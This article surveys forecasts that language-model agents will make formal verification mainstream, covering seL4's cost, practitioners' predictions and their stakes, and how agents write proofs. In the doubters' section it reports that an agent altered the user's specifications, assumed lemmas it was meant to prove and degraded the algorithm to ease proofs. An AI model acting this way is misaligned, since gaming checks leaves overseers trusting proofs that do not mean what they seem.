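# Will language models make formal verification mainstream? What verification practitioners predict

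## What formal verification is and why most software goes without it

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that a program or design meets its specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. Tools for this have existed for decades. As a compiler researcher recounts in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Nicolaas de Bruijn in 1967 built Automath, a language for writing proofs that a computer could check. Coq (now Rocq) followed in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986. Researchers have since used such tools to prove the correctness of a C compiler, CompCert, and an operating-system kernel, seL4. Almost all other software ships without such proofs, and its developers rely on testing, code review and repairs after release.

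### One sorting function, tested and proved

To verify a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, a programmer must first specify what the function should do, and it is easy to leave out part of the specification. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Hillel Wayne, who teaches the design-specification languages TLA+ and Alloy professionally, gives the usual definition, which is that a list l is sorted if l[i] is no greater than l[j] whenever position i comes before position j. But a function that always returns an empty list meets that condition. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of the Rocq textbook *Software Foundations* therefore requires the output to be both sorted and a permutation of the input, meaning that it holds the same numbers, each the same number of times.

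The implementation can be insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted.

A test runs this code on one input, say [3, 1, 2], and compares the result with [1, 2, 3]. If they match, the programmer knows that the function handles [3, 1, 2]. A careful programmer also tests the empty list, a list already in order and a list with repeats. The list with repeats matters because a function that silently drops duplicates will pass every test that contains none. But there are about 10^96 lists of just ten 32-bit integers, and a test suite can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

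A proof that an insertion sort is correct covers input lists of every length, by induction. The empty list is sorted. Suppose the function has put some numbers in order and now inserts one more, x. If x is no greater than the first number, x goes to the front and the list is still in order. Otherwise the first number stays in place, still no greater than anything behind it, and the function inserts x into the rest of the list. The rest is one number shorter, so the same argument applies there. Insertion adds x and removes nothing, so the result is still a permutation of the input. Both properties therefore hold for a list of any length. The specification doesn't cover running time, so a very slow sort could also satisfy it.

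### From push-button tools to proof assistants

Verification tools differ mostly in how much of that argument the user has to supply.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver answers restricted kinds of logical questions automatically, without a hand-written proof. The user gives it a formula about integers or arrays, and it reports that the formula always holds, produces a counterexample, or gives up. For example, it immediately confirms that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. Claims about lists of every length normally require induction, which the solver needs help with. Wayne credits Microsoft's Z3, which appeared around 2006, with making SMT solvers the default engine for proof automation. Programmers mostly use these solvers through other tools.

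A model checker needs a model of the design or program and a property that should hold. It then explores every state the model can reach. The user writes no proof, and if the property fails, the tool prints the exact sequence of steps that breaks it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have found bugs this way that take 35 steps to reproduce. For the sorting function, a model checker could try every list of up to five numbers drawn from 1 to 5, which is 3,906 lists, but this would establish nothing about a list of six. The number of states to check is a persistent problem. Wayne calculates that three processes of four steps each can interleave in 34,650 ways, and that giving each process five possible starting states raises the count to more than four million. Practitioners class model checking a design, or checking a single property such as "never writes outside its memory", as lightweight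 formal methods, which stop short of a full correctness proof.

Auto-active verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and Why3 can prove full correctness for inputs of any size, but the user has to annotate the code with what each function requires and guarantees. Each loop also needs an invariant, which is a fact that holds on every pass. The tool turns the annotated program into formulas and sends them to an SMT solver. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* does this for the sorting example in Why3. The specification takes two lines, one for "sorted" and one for "permutation". The invariants take more thought, because halfway through an insertion one value has been overwritten and is held in a separate variable, so the array is not a permutation of the original. Filliâtre's invariant states that putting that value back would restore a permutation. For systems code, *Lessons Learned From Microkernel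 Verification* (2012) reports about 7,700 tokens of annotation for 2,500 tokens of C.

The solver behind these tools is also sensitive to small changes. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can break a proof that passed the day before, and the failure gives the user little idea what to change. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that AWS, a heavy user of Dafny, blames this instability for slowing the tool's adoption, and that engineers on its verified authorization engine saw it delay deployments.

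Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle require the most work from the user. The user writes the argument and the machine checks each step, with some automation for the routine ones. There is no fixed limit on what a user can prove or how intricate the argument can be, beyond the time somebody is willing to spend on it.

### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

A proof assistant is a large program, full of search procedures and libraries, and large programs have bugs. Its results are credible because every proof must pass through a kernel, a small piece of code that only checks each step against the rules of the logic. The kernel rejects a bad step whether it came from a person or a buggy search procedure. Finding a proof may take months of ingenuity, but checking a finished one is mechanical, so a user who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the person or program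 that found the proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) explain in *seL4* that Isabelle can also export a proof for a separate small checker to examine.

Donaldson applies this to language models, which he treats as tireless but fallible generators of candidate proofs. A hallucinated proof wastes time and computing power, but it cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker. The checker will not catch a mistake in the theorem itself, however. If the programmer forgot the permutation requirement, it would accept a proof that a function that always returns the empty list sorts correctly.

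The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. It is larger for an auto-active verifier than for a proof assistant, because it includes the translation into formulas and usually the solver. Randomised testing has found bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is the standard example of how much work verification takes. It is a microkernel, a deliberately small version of the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), a post forecasting that AI will make verification mainstream, uses seL4 to explain why that had not already happened. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code.

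Where that effort went matters more than the total. The seL4 team worked with two specifications. An abstract one describes what each system call does, and a detailed one, translated automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, contains the data structures and algorithms. The team proved that the detailed specification follows the abstract one and that the C code follows the detailed one. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give this breakdown:

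| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| The kernel itself (Haskell prototype and C code) | 2.2 |
| General frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the abstract and detailed specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the detailed specification and the C code | 3 |

Nearly half of Kleppmann's figure of 20 person-years therefore went into tools that a later project could reuse. Counting only the 11 years of proof specific to seL4, the effort falls to roughly a quarter of a person-day per line. His 200,000 lines likewise include libraries and generated proofs, and the two main proofs come to about 165,000. The seL4 team estimated that a similar kernel built with the same methods would take 8 person-years in all and cost $127 a line, compared with $362 for seL4. The team had an interest in the method, though it had also just done the work.

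Writing the specifications took under 3% of the effort. That figure somewhat understates the work of getting them right, part of which is counted in the proof row. The first proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, and about half of these changes traced back to errors in the algorithms or the design. Most of the remaining proof effort went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them.

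Student projects and a port to another processor exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification exposed another 144, many of them simple typos that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Verification is also hard to extend to larger or changing systems. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) collects studies of the seL4 proofs showing that effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, and that the length of a proof rises with the square of the size of the statement, so doubling the specification should quadruple the work. When the seL4 team added reply capabilities, a new kind of access token, the change touched less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Small, local changes took little work. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on LionsOS, an operating system built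 on top of seL4, concludes that verification, at about $350 a line, costs too much for most systems, and above all for a complete operating system.

### Why most projects never start

Few people can do this work. Wayne says a proof writer has to know mathematics, computer science, the application domain, the particular program and the theorem prover, which he counts as a specialty of its own. Kleppmann estimates that a few hundred people worldwide can write seL4-style proofs, though he calls this a wild guess.

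Formal verification is slow even for people with the skills to do it, because a proof tool requires every step to be justified. Mathematicians routinely assume that a + (b + c) equals (a + b) + c, but someone verifying C++ can't, since adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined and one grouping may overflow where the other does not. The work remains slow even with better automation. Wayne cites Microsoft's IronFleet project, which used a modern verifier and solver and produced 5,000 lines of verified Dafny in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. Donaldson adds that academics tend to build their tools for small, simplified languages, while real code comes with macros, inline assembly and a build system, and that few academics get credit for bridging the gap.

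Kleppmann argues that for most systems the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proof that would remove them, partly because users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Wayne similarly calls full code verification a waste of money for most of the industry, because getting software 90, 95 or 99% correct is far cheaper than getting it fully correct, and types, tests and careful review are usually enough to do it. Donaldson's career supports this view. He worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, then moved to fuzzing, which runs a program on randomly generated inputs. Fuzzing gives no guarantees, but it found bugs that developers confirmed and fixed in systems with millions of lines of code.

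The effort required is only part of the reason most software goes unverified. Verifying a design with a model checker is much easier than verifying code and has caught serious errors, yet most programmers don't do it. Wayne thinks this barrier is social, because programmers distrust documents that can fall out of sync with the code and assume their diagrams and pseudocode are enough. He also considers finding the right specification one of the hardest parts of verification, since people think of their requirements in human terms, and many of those are hard to translate into logic.

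Verification did take hold in a few places. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, says engineers now almost routinely verify complex microprocessors, separation kernels (which keep programs on one machine isolated from each other), real-time operating systems, fault-tolerant algorithms and cryptographic libraries. But Wayne and Kleppmann both remark that most people who write code for aircraft and medical devices do not use formal methods. The successes tend to be components with a short specification that everyone agrees on. CompCert's amounts to "never miscompile". In *formal methods*, its guide for prospective clients, Galois, which sells verification services, advises an aircraft maker to consider proof for the flight controls and something cheaper for the entertainment system.

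Much of the work in these accounts is writing proof scripts and annotations for a machine to check, and language-model agents can now attempt it. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text and code, that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Software around the model edits files or runs commands according to the model's output and returns the results to it, until the task is done or the budget runs out. A proof agent's tools include a proof checker, so it can write a proof, run the checker, read the errors and try again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes one such session, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted proof skeletons and helper lemmas, compiled them and worked through the errors, sometimes for hours unattended. The researcher wrote no proof code, but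 chose which part of the proof to tackle next and, in the few places where the agent got stuck, explained the underlying reasoning in ordinary language.

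## Who predicts that language models will change this, and by when

Between September 2025 and October 2026, several people who build verification tools or apply them to real software predicted that proof agents would make formal verification mainstream. None of the forecasters cited below gives a probability, and the closest any of them comes to a date is Kleppmann's "in the next few years". They mean different things by success, and most work for organisations that would profit from it.

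### Dodds and Kleppmann: proofs without experts

In September 2025, Mike Dodds of Galois published *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an account of using Claude Code to formalise one of his old papers in Lean. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, had found that length growing quickly with each new model. Dodds wrote that if the growth continued, models "may soon" prove theorems as well as human experts or better, through general ability alone.

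Dodds predicted a "bitter lesson" for formal methods. AI researchers use the phrase for fields in which general-purpose models, given more computing power, overtook systems built by specialists. Dodds thought much of the skilled work his colleagues value would become obsolete in the same way. He still expected ideas from formal methods to be essential in the long run, because a model needs tools to break down and debug a proof just as a person does. He described a future in which theorem proving is "cheap, abundant, and automatic" and no longer needs experts.

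Dodds based his forecast on the growing length of tasks that models can complete. In METR's measurements, the length of task that the best model completes half the time rose from a few hours in August 2025 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. The trend has held, although METR measures software work in general rather than proofs. Dodds suspected, however, that the agent had made his own project slower than working by hand, because it took an expert to find the agent's rare conceptual mistakes.

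Cheaper proofs would bring Galois more customers but also devalue the expertise it sells, so the forecast doesn't simply serve the company's interest. Galois makes a more promotional claim for HighVoltage, a joint project with Math, Inc. funded by a centre at the research institute RAND. On the project's page, *High Voltage*, Galois claims that AI can cut verification from person-years to person-days, but concedes that it still has to prove this at scale.

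Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, wrote on 8 December 2025 that a specialist still has to guide a model through a proof, but that it is "not hard to extrapolate" to full automation "in the next few years". He thinks formal verification would then be likely to go mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He cites cost, and also thinks AI-generated code creates a new demand for proofs, because a proof would let programmers skip the human review that such code otherwise needs. He imagines a programmer stating the properties a piece of code should have and letting a model write the code and the proof. The programmer wouldn't read the code, just as programmers today don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

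Kleppmann's prediction about automation will have been wrong if specialists are still steering proofs of ordinary code around 2030. His prediction that verification will become mainstream is harder to refute, because he adds that the limiting factor will soon be culture rather than technology. That would explain why few programmers wanted proofs even if they became easy to produce. He has less to gain than the other optimists, since his post advertises no verification product and only asks readers to support his writing.

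### De Moura: verified components that everyone shares

Leonardo de Moura, who created the Z3 solver and then Lean, predicted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (28 February 2026) that the critical parts of the software stack will be rebuilt "layer by layer" with proofs built in. He wrote that the question is "not whether this happens, but when", and gave no date.

He expects engineers and AI agents to first use Lean to verify existing code, and then build replacements in Lean from scratch. His list starts with cryptography, because everything else relies on it, and goes on to core libraries, storage engines such as SQLite, parsers and network protocols, and compilers. Under this plan, most developers would never write a proof and would pick verified components the way they now pick open-source libraries.

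De Moura argues for starting with components because their proofs can be combined, unlike tests. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together because one breaks an assumption the other makes. If both are proved correct against a shared specification, their assumptions match by construction and the combination is also correct. The advantage of proofs should therefore grow with the size of the system, but it depends on somebody writing a shared specification for every interface.

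His main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), in which a general-purpose AI agent converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data. He concluded that the main obstacle to verified software is now the readiness of the verification platform rather than AI capability. One success is weak evidence for that conclusion. He acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system because it runs sequentially and has a clear published standard.

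A June 2026 talk from the same organisation, the Lean FRO, was more cautious. It concluded that generative AI is "not enough", and that conventional proof automation and the ability to handle large programs matter as much. Lean's standard machinery slowed down disproportionately as a test program grew, so the team built a new framework because verifying something as large as the Signal messaging software would otherwise have been too slow. This fits de Moura's view that the platform needs work, and means that better models would not have been sufficient.

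De Moura also thinks verified code generation could cut the certification of aircraft, cars and medical devices from years to weeks. Regulators would have to accept proofs in place of much of the evidence they now require, and he doesn't discuss whether they would.

His forecast has no date, so slow progress cannot refute it, but it can be checked one component at a time. If developers kept choosing the ordinary SQLite over a verified version that performed well, that would count against the forecast. He writes that the mission will have succeeded even if something better than Lean replaces it.

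De Moura is a vice president at AWS and chief architect of the Lean FRO, a non-profit that depends on gifts. These include $5 million from Simons Foundation International, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), and $5 million from Alex Gerko in July 2025, according to the timeline on the Lean website. His essay lists what a verification platform for AI needs, including an open-source licence, a small kernel and a large library of existing proofs, and Lean meets every requirement. He may well have built Lean that way because he believes in the requirements, but the list is not a neutral comparison of tools.

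De Moura was still making the case in October 2026, in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, whose introduction calls the verified stack a "vision". More concretely, he reported that two of the independent programs that check Lean proofs have now been verified themselves, with a third "coming soon".

### Cook: specification spreads first

Byron Cook founded the automated reasoning group at AWS more than ten years ago. In February 2026 Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, asked him what software builders should watch in the coming year. In the interview, published on All Things Distributed as *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, Cook said that coding agents and formal proof "will completely change how code is written", and that this was already happening inside Amazon. He added that "specification is becoming mainstream".

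He credited the second change to two AWS products. One is Kiro, a programming environment built around an AI agent, in which the programmer works from a specification. The other, automated reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a formalised set of rules, such as a company's leave policy. Neither requires the customer to prove a program correct.

Cook named three obstacles. First, autoformalization has to become good enough for people without specialist knowledge to write and understand specifications. Second, groups of people have to agree on what their rules mean. He had seen teams at Amazon struggle with this when they tried to define how its access policies work. Third, the underlying logical problems are extremely hard or, in the general case, impossible to solve automatically, so scaling "will always be a challenge". Better models may help with the first and third, but they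 can't settle a disagreement about what a rule should be.

Cook sounded more confident that spring. He told Software Engineering Daily that his group once had about five people who could operate theorem provers, and that those people now run thousands of proof-search jobs at the same time. He put the productivity gain at "1000X", saw no limit to it, and said he had not expected to see this in his lifetime. He published no measurement to support the figure, which describes a few experts in an unusual position. He had told Vogels that Amazon can trust code from agents partly because it spent ten years proving its most critical components and can rerun those proofs after each change, but a company starting now has no such proofs.

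Cook guesses that about 3,000 people worldwide specialize in automated reasoning, while Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people can write proofs like seL4's. The two guesses may be compatible, because Cook seems to be counting the whole field.

AWS checks customers' access policies and network settings with SMT solvers and similar tools, which are extremely fast. Cook also predicted that "no LLM will ever beat them," and he expects models to call these tools. He has a direct stake because AWS, like several startups, is building products that combine Lean with language models, and he said he would love people to use the AWS ones.

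### Barrett and Sergey: from years to hours

Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey co-founded a startup, &Truth, on the prediction that AI will make formal verification much faster. Barrett is a Stanford professor who co-created the SMT solver cvc5, and Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore built a verifier for distributed protocols in Lean. &Truth announced itself on 29 October 2026 with $70 million in funding. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports the company's claim that AI makes formal verification at least 100 times faster and that &Truth's own automation makes it another 100 times faster. Work that takes months or years would then take hours or minutes.

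The two factors multiply to 10,000. At 2,000 working hours a year, that would cut the 20 person-years spent on seL4 to four hours. The announcement gave no benchmark results for either factor, but there is some evidence for the first. According to Inc. Russia, a researcher who joined &Truth in August had used an AI tool to verify the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months. That is roughly a two-hundredfold saving in hours on one project.

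Barrett's public statements are more modest than the company's figures. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that it is now possible "to do something that was not possible before", and that the methods behind recent AI proofs in mathematics also apply to software. Metz writes that the aim is verification in hours or days. He also reports that training AI for code is significantly harder than for mathematics, whose rules have been settled for centuries.

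&Truth has well-funded competitors. In March 2026 Axiom Math raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, and its founder, Carina Hong, called code verification "probably the next frontier", according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Investment on this scale is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because it can make sense for venture capitalists to back a company that will probably fail if the payoff from success would be large enough.

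### The doubters

Arnaud Spiwack accepts that proofs are getting easier to produce but doubts that this will change programming in the way Kleppmann expects. He used to lead research and development at the software consultancy Tweag, and wrote his doctorate on proofs about programs. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026), published on 10 September, describes his test of the strongest version of the idea, in which he wrote only specifications and a few type definitions, and an agent wrote the remaining code and all the proofs. The program was a small SAT solver, which decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

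This was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks writing only the program by hand would have been faster still. The solver was easy to specify, but the main invariant for its proof ran to about 50 lines. He got it wrong at first, so the agent spent a long time trying to prove something false. He estimates that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program.

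Spiwack also had to read the code, which Kleppmann hopes programmers won't need to do. A specification of a SAT solver's answers doesn't cover how efficiently it finds them, and the agent would worsen the algorithm when that made a proof easier. The agent also altered his specifications and assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove. Kleppmann's comparison with compilers holds only if the specification covers everything the programmer cares about, and in Spiwack's experience it rarely does.

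He concluded that he is "really not convinced" that generating code under formal proofs is the future of programming, though he says the experiment was small and it may not be fair to judge a whole discipline by it. He was impressed by how well the agent repaired proofs after a change to the program. Because proofs now take less work, he expects them to become reasonable in places where they were unthinkable a few years ago. He also discloses that he has an interest in the question, since he sells programming expertise and argues that specification experts will not replace it.

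Will Wilson runs Antithesis, which tests software by running it in a simulator and injecting faults. He agrees with de Moura about the problem but recommends a different remedy. In Antithesis' talk *We won, what now?*, he argues that AI coding has turned software correctness from a niche concern into a mainstream one, because checking code now takes longer than producing it. In an April 2026 press release (Antithesis, 2026), he said that the company's testing technology can solve the problem "in a practical way today".

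Around the time of the &Truth launch, Wilson also argued that a mathematical proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or user mistakes, according to Inc. Russia. It also reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more bugs in the code with its own tests. This objection is more useful than the general one because it comes from a firm that paid for proofs. Inc. Russia doesn't report what the proofs covered, so it is unclear whether the bugs lay outside the specification or the verification was at fault. Wilson has an obvious reason to favour testing, since investors led by a customer, the trading firm Jane Street, put $105 million into Antithesis in late 2025.

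June Andronick and Gerwin Klein worked on the seL4 proof and now lead Proofcraft, a verification company. They warn, again according to Inc. Russia, that developers who let AI automate the specification may get a false sense of security. They know how often specifications are wrong because they had to correct seL4's. Unlike Wilson, they would gain commercially from wider use of proof, although a warning against automation also favours firms that employ experts.

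### The forecasts side by side

The fourth column is an inference from each person's argument, since none of them named a result that would refute it.

| Who and when | Prediction or doubt | Time given | What would count against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodds, September 2025 | Models prove theorems as well as experts, and proof becomes cheap and automatic | "soon", if METR's trend continues | The trend continues and proofs still need experts | Galois sells verification |
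| Kleppmann, December 2025 | Models write proofs unaided, and verification goes mainstream | "next few years", then "foreseeable future" | Specialists still guide routine proofs around 2030 | No verification product |
| De Moura, February 2026 | Verified components replace the critical software stack | None | Good verified components exist and developers ignore them | Created Lean, works for AWS |
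| Cook, February and spring 2026 | Agents and proof change how people write code, and specification becomes mainstream | Already under way | Few programmers outside Amazon write formal specifications | AWS sells the tools |
| Barrett and Sergey, October 2026 | Verification takes hours instead of months or years | None | Independent tests fail to reproduce the speed-up | Co-founded &Truth |
| Spiwack, September 2026 | Proofs get cheaper, but generating code from specifications is probably not the future | None | Teams ship proved code faster than ordinary code | Sells programming expertise |
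| Wilson, April and autumn 2026 | Testing is the practical answer, and proof leaves bugs behind | "today" | Testing stops finding bugs in proved systems | Antithesis sells testing |
| Andronick and Klein, autumn 2026 | Automated specifications may mislead developers | None | Machine-written specifications survive expert audit | Proofcraft sells verification |

The optimists' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent of one another. Cook and de Moura both work at AWS. Barrett said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon calls his solver billions of times a day. In June the Lean FRO listed him, with Stanford and Amazon affiliations, alongside de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a library of formalised computer science that &Truth is building on. Sebastian Ullrich, who co-founded the Lean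 FRO with de Moura, joined &Truth the day it launched and kept his post at the non-profit (Ullrich 2026). These people know the technology unusually well, but they have seen much of the same evidence and have largely committed to the same tool.

### What "mainstream" would mean

Kleppmann uses "mainstream" to mean that proving code becomes a routine part of writing it. Dodds foresees automatic theorem proving, and &Truth plans to check code in any language, both of which would be steps toward this. Routine proof would be the largest change, because programmers would need a specification for each piece of software they want to prove, including software that has none now. One could test the prediction by measuring the share of new code that ships with a proof.

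Cook's remark about specification could come true even if little code is proved correct. Latent Space reports that Kiro uses cvc5 to analyse specifications and generate tests. A programmer could therefore write specifications in Kiro every day and get better tests but no proofs, which would be useful but different from what Kleppmann predicts.

De Moura's version could come true without most programmers noticing. If the cryptography, compression and storage beneath an application were all formally verified, its developers would benefit without writing a specification, though their own code would remain unverified. This version may be the easiest to achieve because it requires the least of ordinary developers. The successes before language models also followed this pattern.

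Wilson uses "mainstream" to describe a change in attitude. He thinks correctness is already a mainstream concern and that testing may be enough to address it. A survey showing that most companies "verify" AI-generated code would support his view but would not settle the other three forecasts, because "verifying" commonly includes having agents run tests or critique their own output.

### Earlier forecasts

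Researchers have expected program proving to spread before. Tony Hoare, who devised one of the standard logics for reasoning about programs, argued in 1969 that proving programs could help solve three of the most pressing problems in software: reliability, documentation and compatibility. He also warned that proving programs would be difficult even for very good programmers.

In 1996 Hoare wrote that researchers ten years earlier had expected programmers to welcome formal methods as software grew larger and more critical, and that he had been "the most mistaken among them". In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* he credited software's reliability to careful management, design review, testing, the steady repair of products in use and defensive programming. Cost was only part of his explanation, because he had also concluded that the world didn't suffer much from the kind of problem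 his research set out to solve. Cheaper proofs don't answer that objection, but Kleppmann and de Moura also argue that AI now produces code faster than people can review it, so the methods Hoare credited may no longer keep up.

Hoare tried again in the 2000s with the Verified Software Initiative, a research programme he and three colleagues set out in a 2009 manifesto. Its planners allowed about fifteen years to produce a comprehensive theory of programming, a set of tools that could apply it to large programs, and a collection of verified programs to replace unverified ones. The third target is very close to de Moura's verified stack. Fifteen years from the manifesto was 2024. By then seL4 and CompCert had shown that experts could verify real systems, but verification had not spread to ordinary software. De Moura's essay sets no deadline that would allow his prediction to be judged in this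 way.

The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods, by Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol, gathered opinion more systematically. In it, 130 invited experts answered 30 questions about the past, present and future of formal methods. About seven in ten cited engineers' lack of training as a factor limiting industrial use. The survey doesn't cover the views of programmers outside the field, and it predates models that could write useful proofs. An agent that writes the proofs would reduce the need for training, but engineers would still have to learn to read a specification and judge whether it is the right one.

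## How language models write proofs, and how well

A proof agent rarely gets a proof right the first time. Suppose a programmer asks one for a Lean proof that the insertion sort described earlier returns a sorted list. The agent would go through these steps:

1. It reads the code and writes a plan. It needs a main theorem about the sort and a lemma, which is that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted.
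2. It writes both statements in Lean and puts the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so the programmer can check the statements before anyone spends effort on the proofs.
3. It replaces one `sorry` with an attempted proof.
4. It runs Lean on the file.
5. Lean rejects the proof and prints the facts available at the point of failure, along with the goal still to prove. Say the list starts with y and the new number x is larger than y. What remains is to show that y is still no greater than anything behind it.
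6. The agent works out what is missing. It needs to know that insertion adds x and nothing else, so it states that as a new lemma, with its own `sorry`, and goes back to step 3.

A Lean proof is finished when Lean accepts the file and no placeholders remain. Verus has a similar placeholder, `admit()`, and accepts proofs that contain it, so an unfinished proof can look complete to anyone who doesn't check for placeholders.

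When a proof attempt produces an error, the fault may lie in the proof, in the formal description of the program, or in the program itself. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes AI-GREEMENT, a system in which agents look for new protocols that keep several computers in agreement and try to prove them safe in Lean. If the agent described the protocol wrongly, it corrects the description. If the protocol itself has a flaw, the agent has to change the protocol, update the description and attempt the proof again. Researchers still check by hand that the description matches the intended protocol.

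### Why strict checkers help

Dodds thinks Claude Code does well in Lean partly because Lean is so strict. A Python program with a subtle error will usually run, and the agent gets no sign of it. Lean stops at a step that doesn't follow and reports what was missing. People find this exhausting, but it gives an agent something specific to fix on every pass. About halfway through his project, Dodds installed an add-on that lets the agent inspect the state of an unfinished proof, search the code and test small snippets, and the agent became noticeably better at proving theorems. He suggests that tools for agents should be stricter than tools for people and give more information about each failure.

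*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes using agents to write verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language built for proof. Its main lesson is that an agent can only achieve what it receives feedback on. In one case, the agent swapped two fields while deriving an encryption key. Every proof still passed, and the mistake only appeared when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, the standard SSH implementation.

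De Moura cites the value of feedback as a reason to prefer Lean to verifiers that rely on SMT solvers, which in his view return only a pass or a fail and leave a model with nothing to learn from. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem from Verus. The proof of a loop that finds the largest number in an array fails with the message that the invariant does not hold at the end of the loop body, but the message doesn't show why. The underlying query is 7,083 lines long, and the solver returns "unknown" with a 3,130-line log.

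Their remedy is to have the model write a much smaller query about the same loop, for instance by assuming an array of two elements. The solver then returns a case where both numbers are −1 and the running maximum is 0. Because this case shows that the invariant allows a maximum that isn't in the array, the model can then strengthen the invariant. With this addition, the system solved 38% more tasks on average than the previous best one, at about four cents a task. So a solver-based tool can give a model good feedback if someone does the extra work. A few months later, agents proved an entire production library in Verus.

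### Proving theorems is one task of five

Before he tried Claude Code, Dodds installed some models that researchers had trained specifically to prove Lean theorems. None of them helped much. In his Galois post he explains this by how little of his work consists of proving a theorem that somebody has already stated. He lists five tasks:

- working out which concepts and theorems a theory needs
- expressing them in Lean's syntax, types and libraries
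- breaking large theorems into smaller lemmas
- proving individual theorems
- finding out why Lean rejected something

The specialised models did only the fourth task. In practice the tasks also depend on one another. Dodds once tried to prove that a function was associative and discovered that it was not, because of a data type he had chosen much earlier. He had to replace the type and rework definitions and proofs throughout the project. He calls this work proof engineering because it is more like maintaining a large program than solving a puzzle, and that similarity led him to try an agent built for software development.

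Dodds's test case was *Deny-Guarantee Reasoning*, a 2009 paper he had co-written on proving that the threads of a concurrent program don't interfere with one another. He had forgotten almost all of the details. Claude Code converted the paper to text and wrote a plan, and Dodds told it to work through the plan stage by stage, stating theorems with `sorry` before proving them. He wrote almost no Lean himself. He stopped to report his progress about halfway through the plan, with 2,535 lines of Lean, about 1,232 of them proof.

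The agent's first attempt usually went in the right direction but needed at least one more round with Dodds. Occasionally it completed a large task in one pass. Fairly often it got stuck and kept trying the same fix, typically after a change to a core definition that affected everything else. It also sometimes failed to correct trivial errors, many of them in parsing, possibly because Lean's parse error messages are less informative than its other error messages.

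The failures that wasted the most time were rare. The agent would misunderstand a concept without causing an error, write the misunderstanding into its comments, and then rely on those comments in later rounds. Because of these mistakes, he suspects the agent slowed him down. He didn't time either version, so this is one expert's impression of a model that was current in mid-2025.

### From a research paper to working code

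In Kim Morrison's zlib experiment, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression library, including DEFLATE, its core algorithm. This version passed zlib's existing tests, which is evidence that it behaves like zlib. Claude then proved the main theorem, that decompression recovers the original data, for every compression level and every input smaller than one gibibyte. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress when de Moura wrote about the experiment in February 2026.

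The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. Claude used a step counter, which Lean programmers call fuel, to bound how long the procedure runs, and chose a bound large enough to finish the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

The theorem is narrower than "zlib is correct". It covers the new Lean program, but devices that depend on zlib run the C version. It doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, and a round trip through one program doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed file. The tests cover some of that. De Moura gives no figures for time or cost and describes the human guidance only as minimal.

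Existing C code can also be verified without rewriting it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) does this for parts of liblzma, the compression library in xz-utils. Agents wrote and repaired Rocq proofs for 22 functions, and people approved every change to a specification before the agents could use it. The proofs cover only memory safety, and only for part of the decoder. The work also exposed operations on null pointers that the C standard leaves undefined, which would be easy to miss in review because they usually do no harm.

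Agents have also moved an existing proof from one proof assistant to another. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents ported the verified CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks. The original proof already contained the invariants and the structure of the argument, so the port is better evidence of how much proof text agents can handle than of how well they find new proofs.

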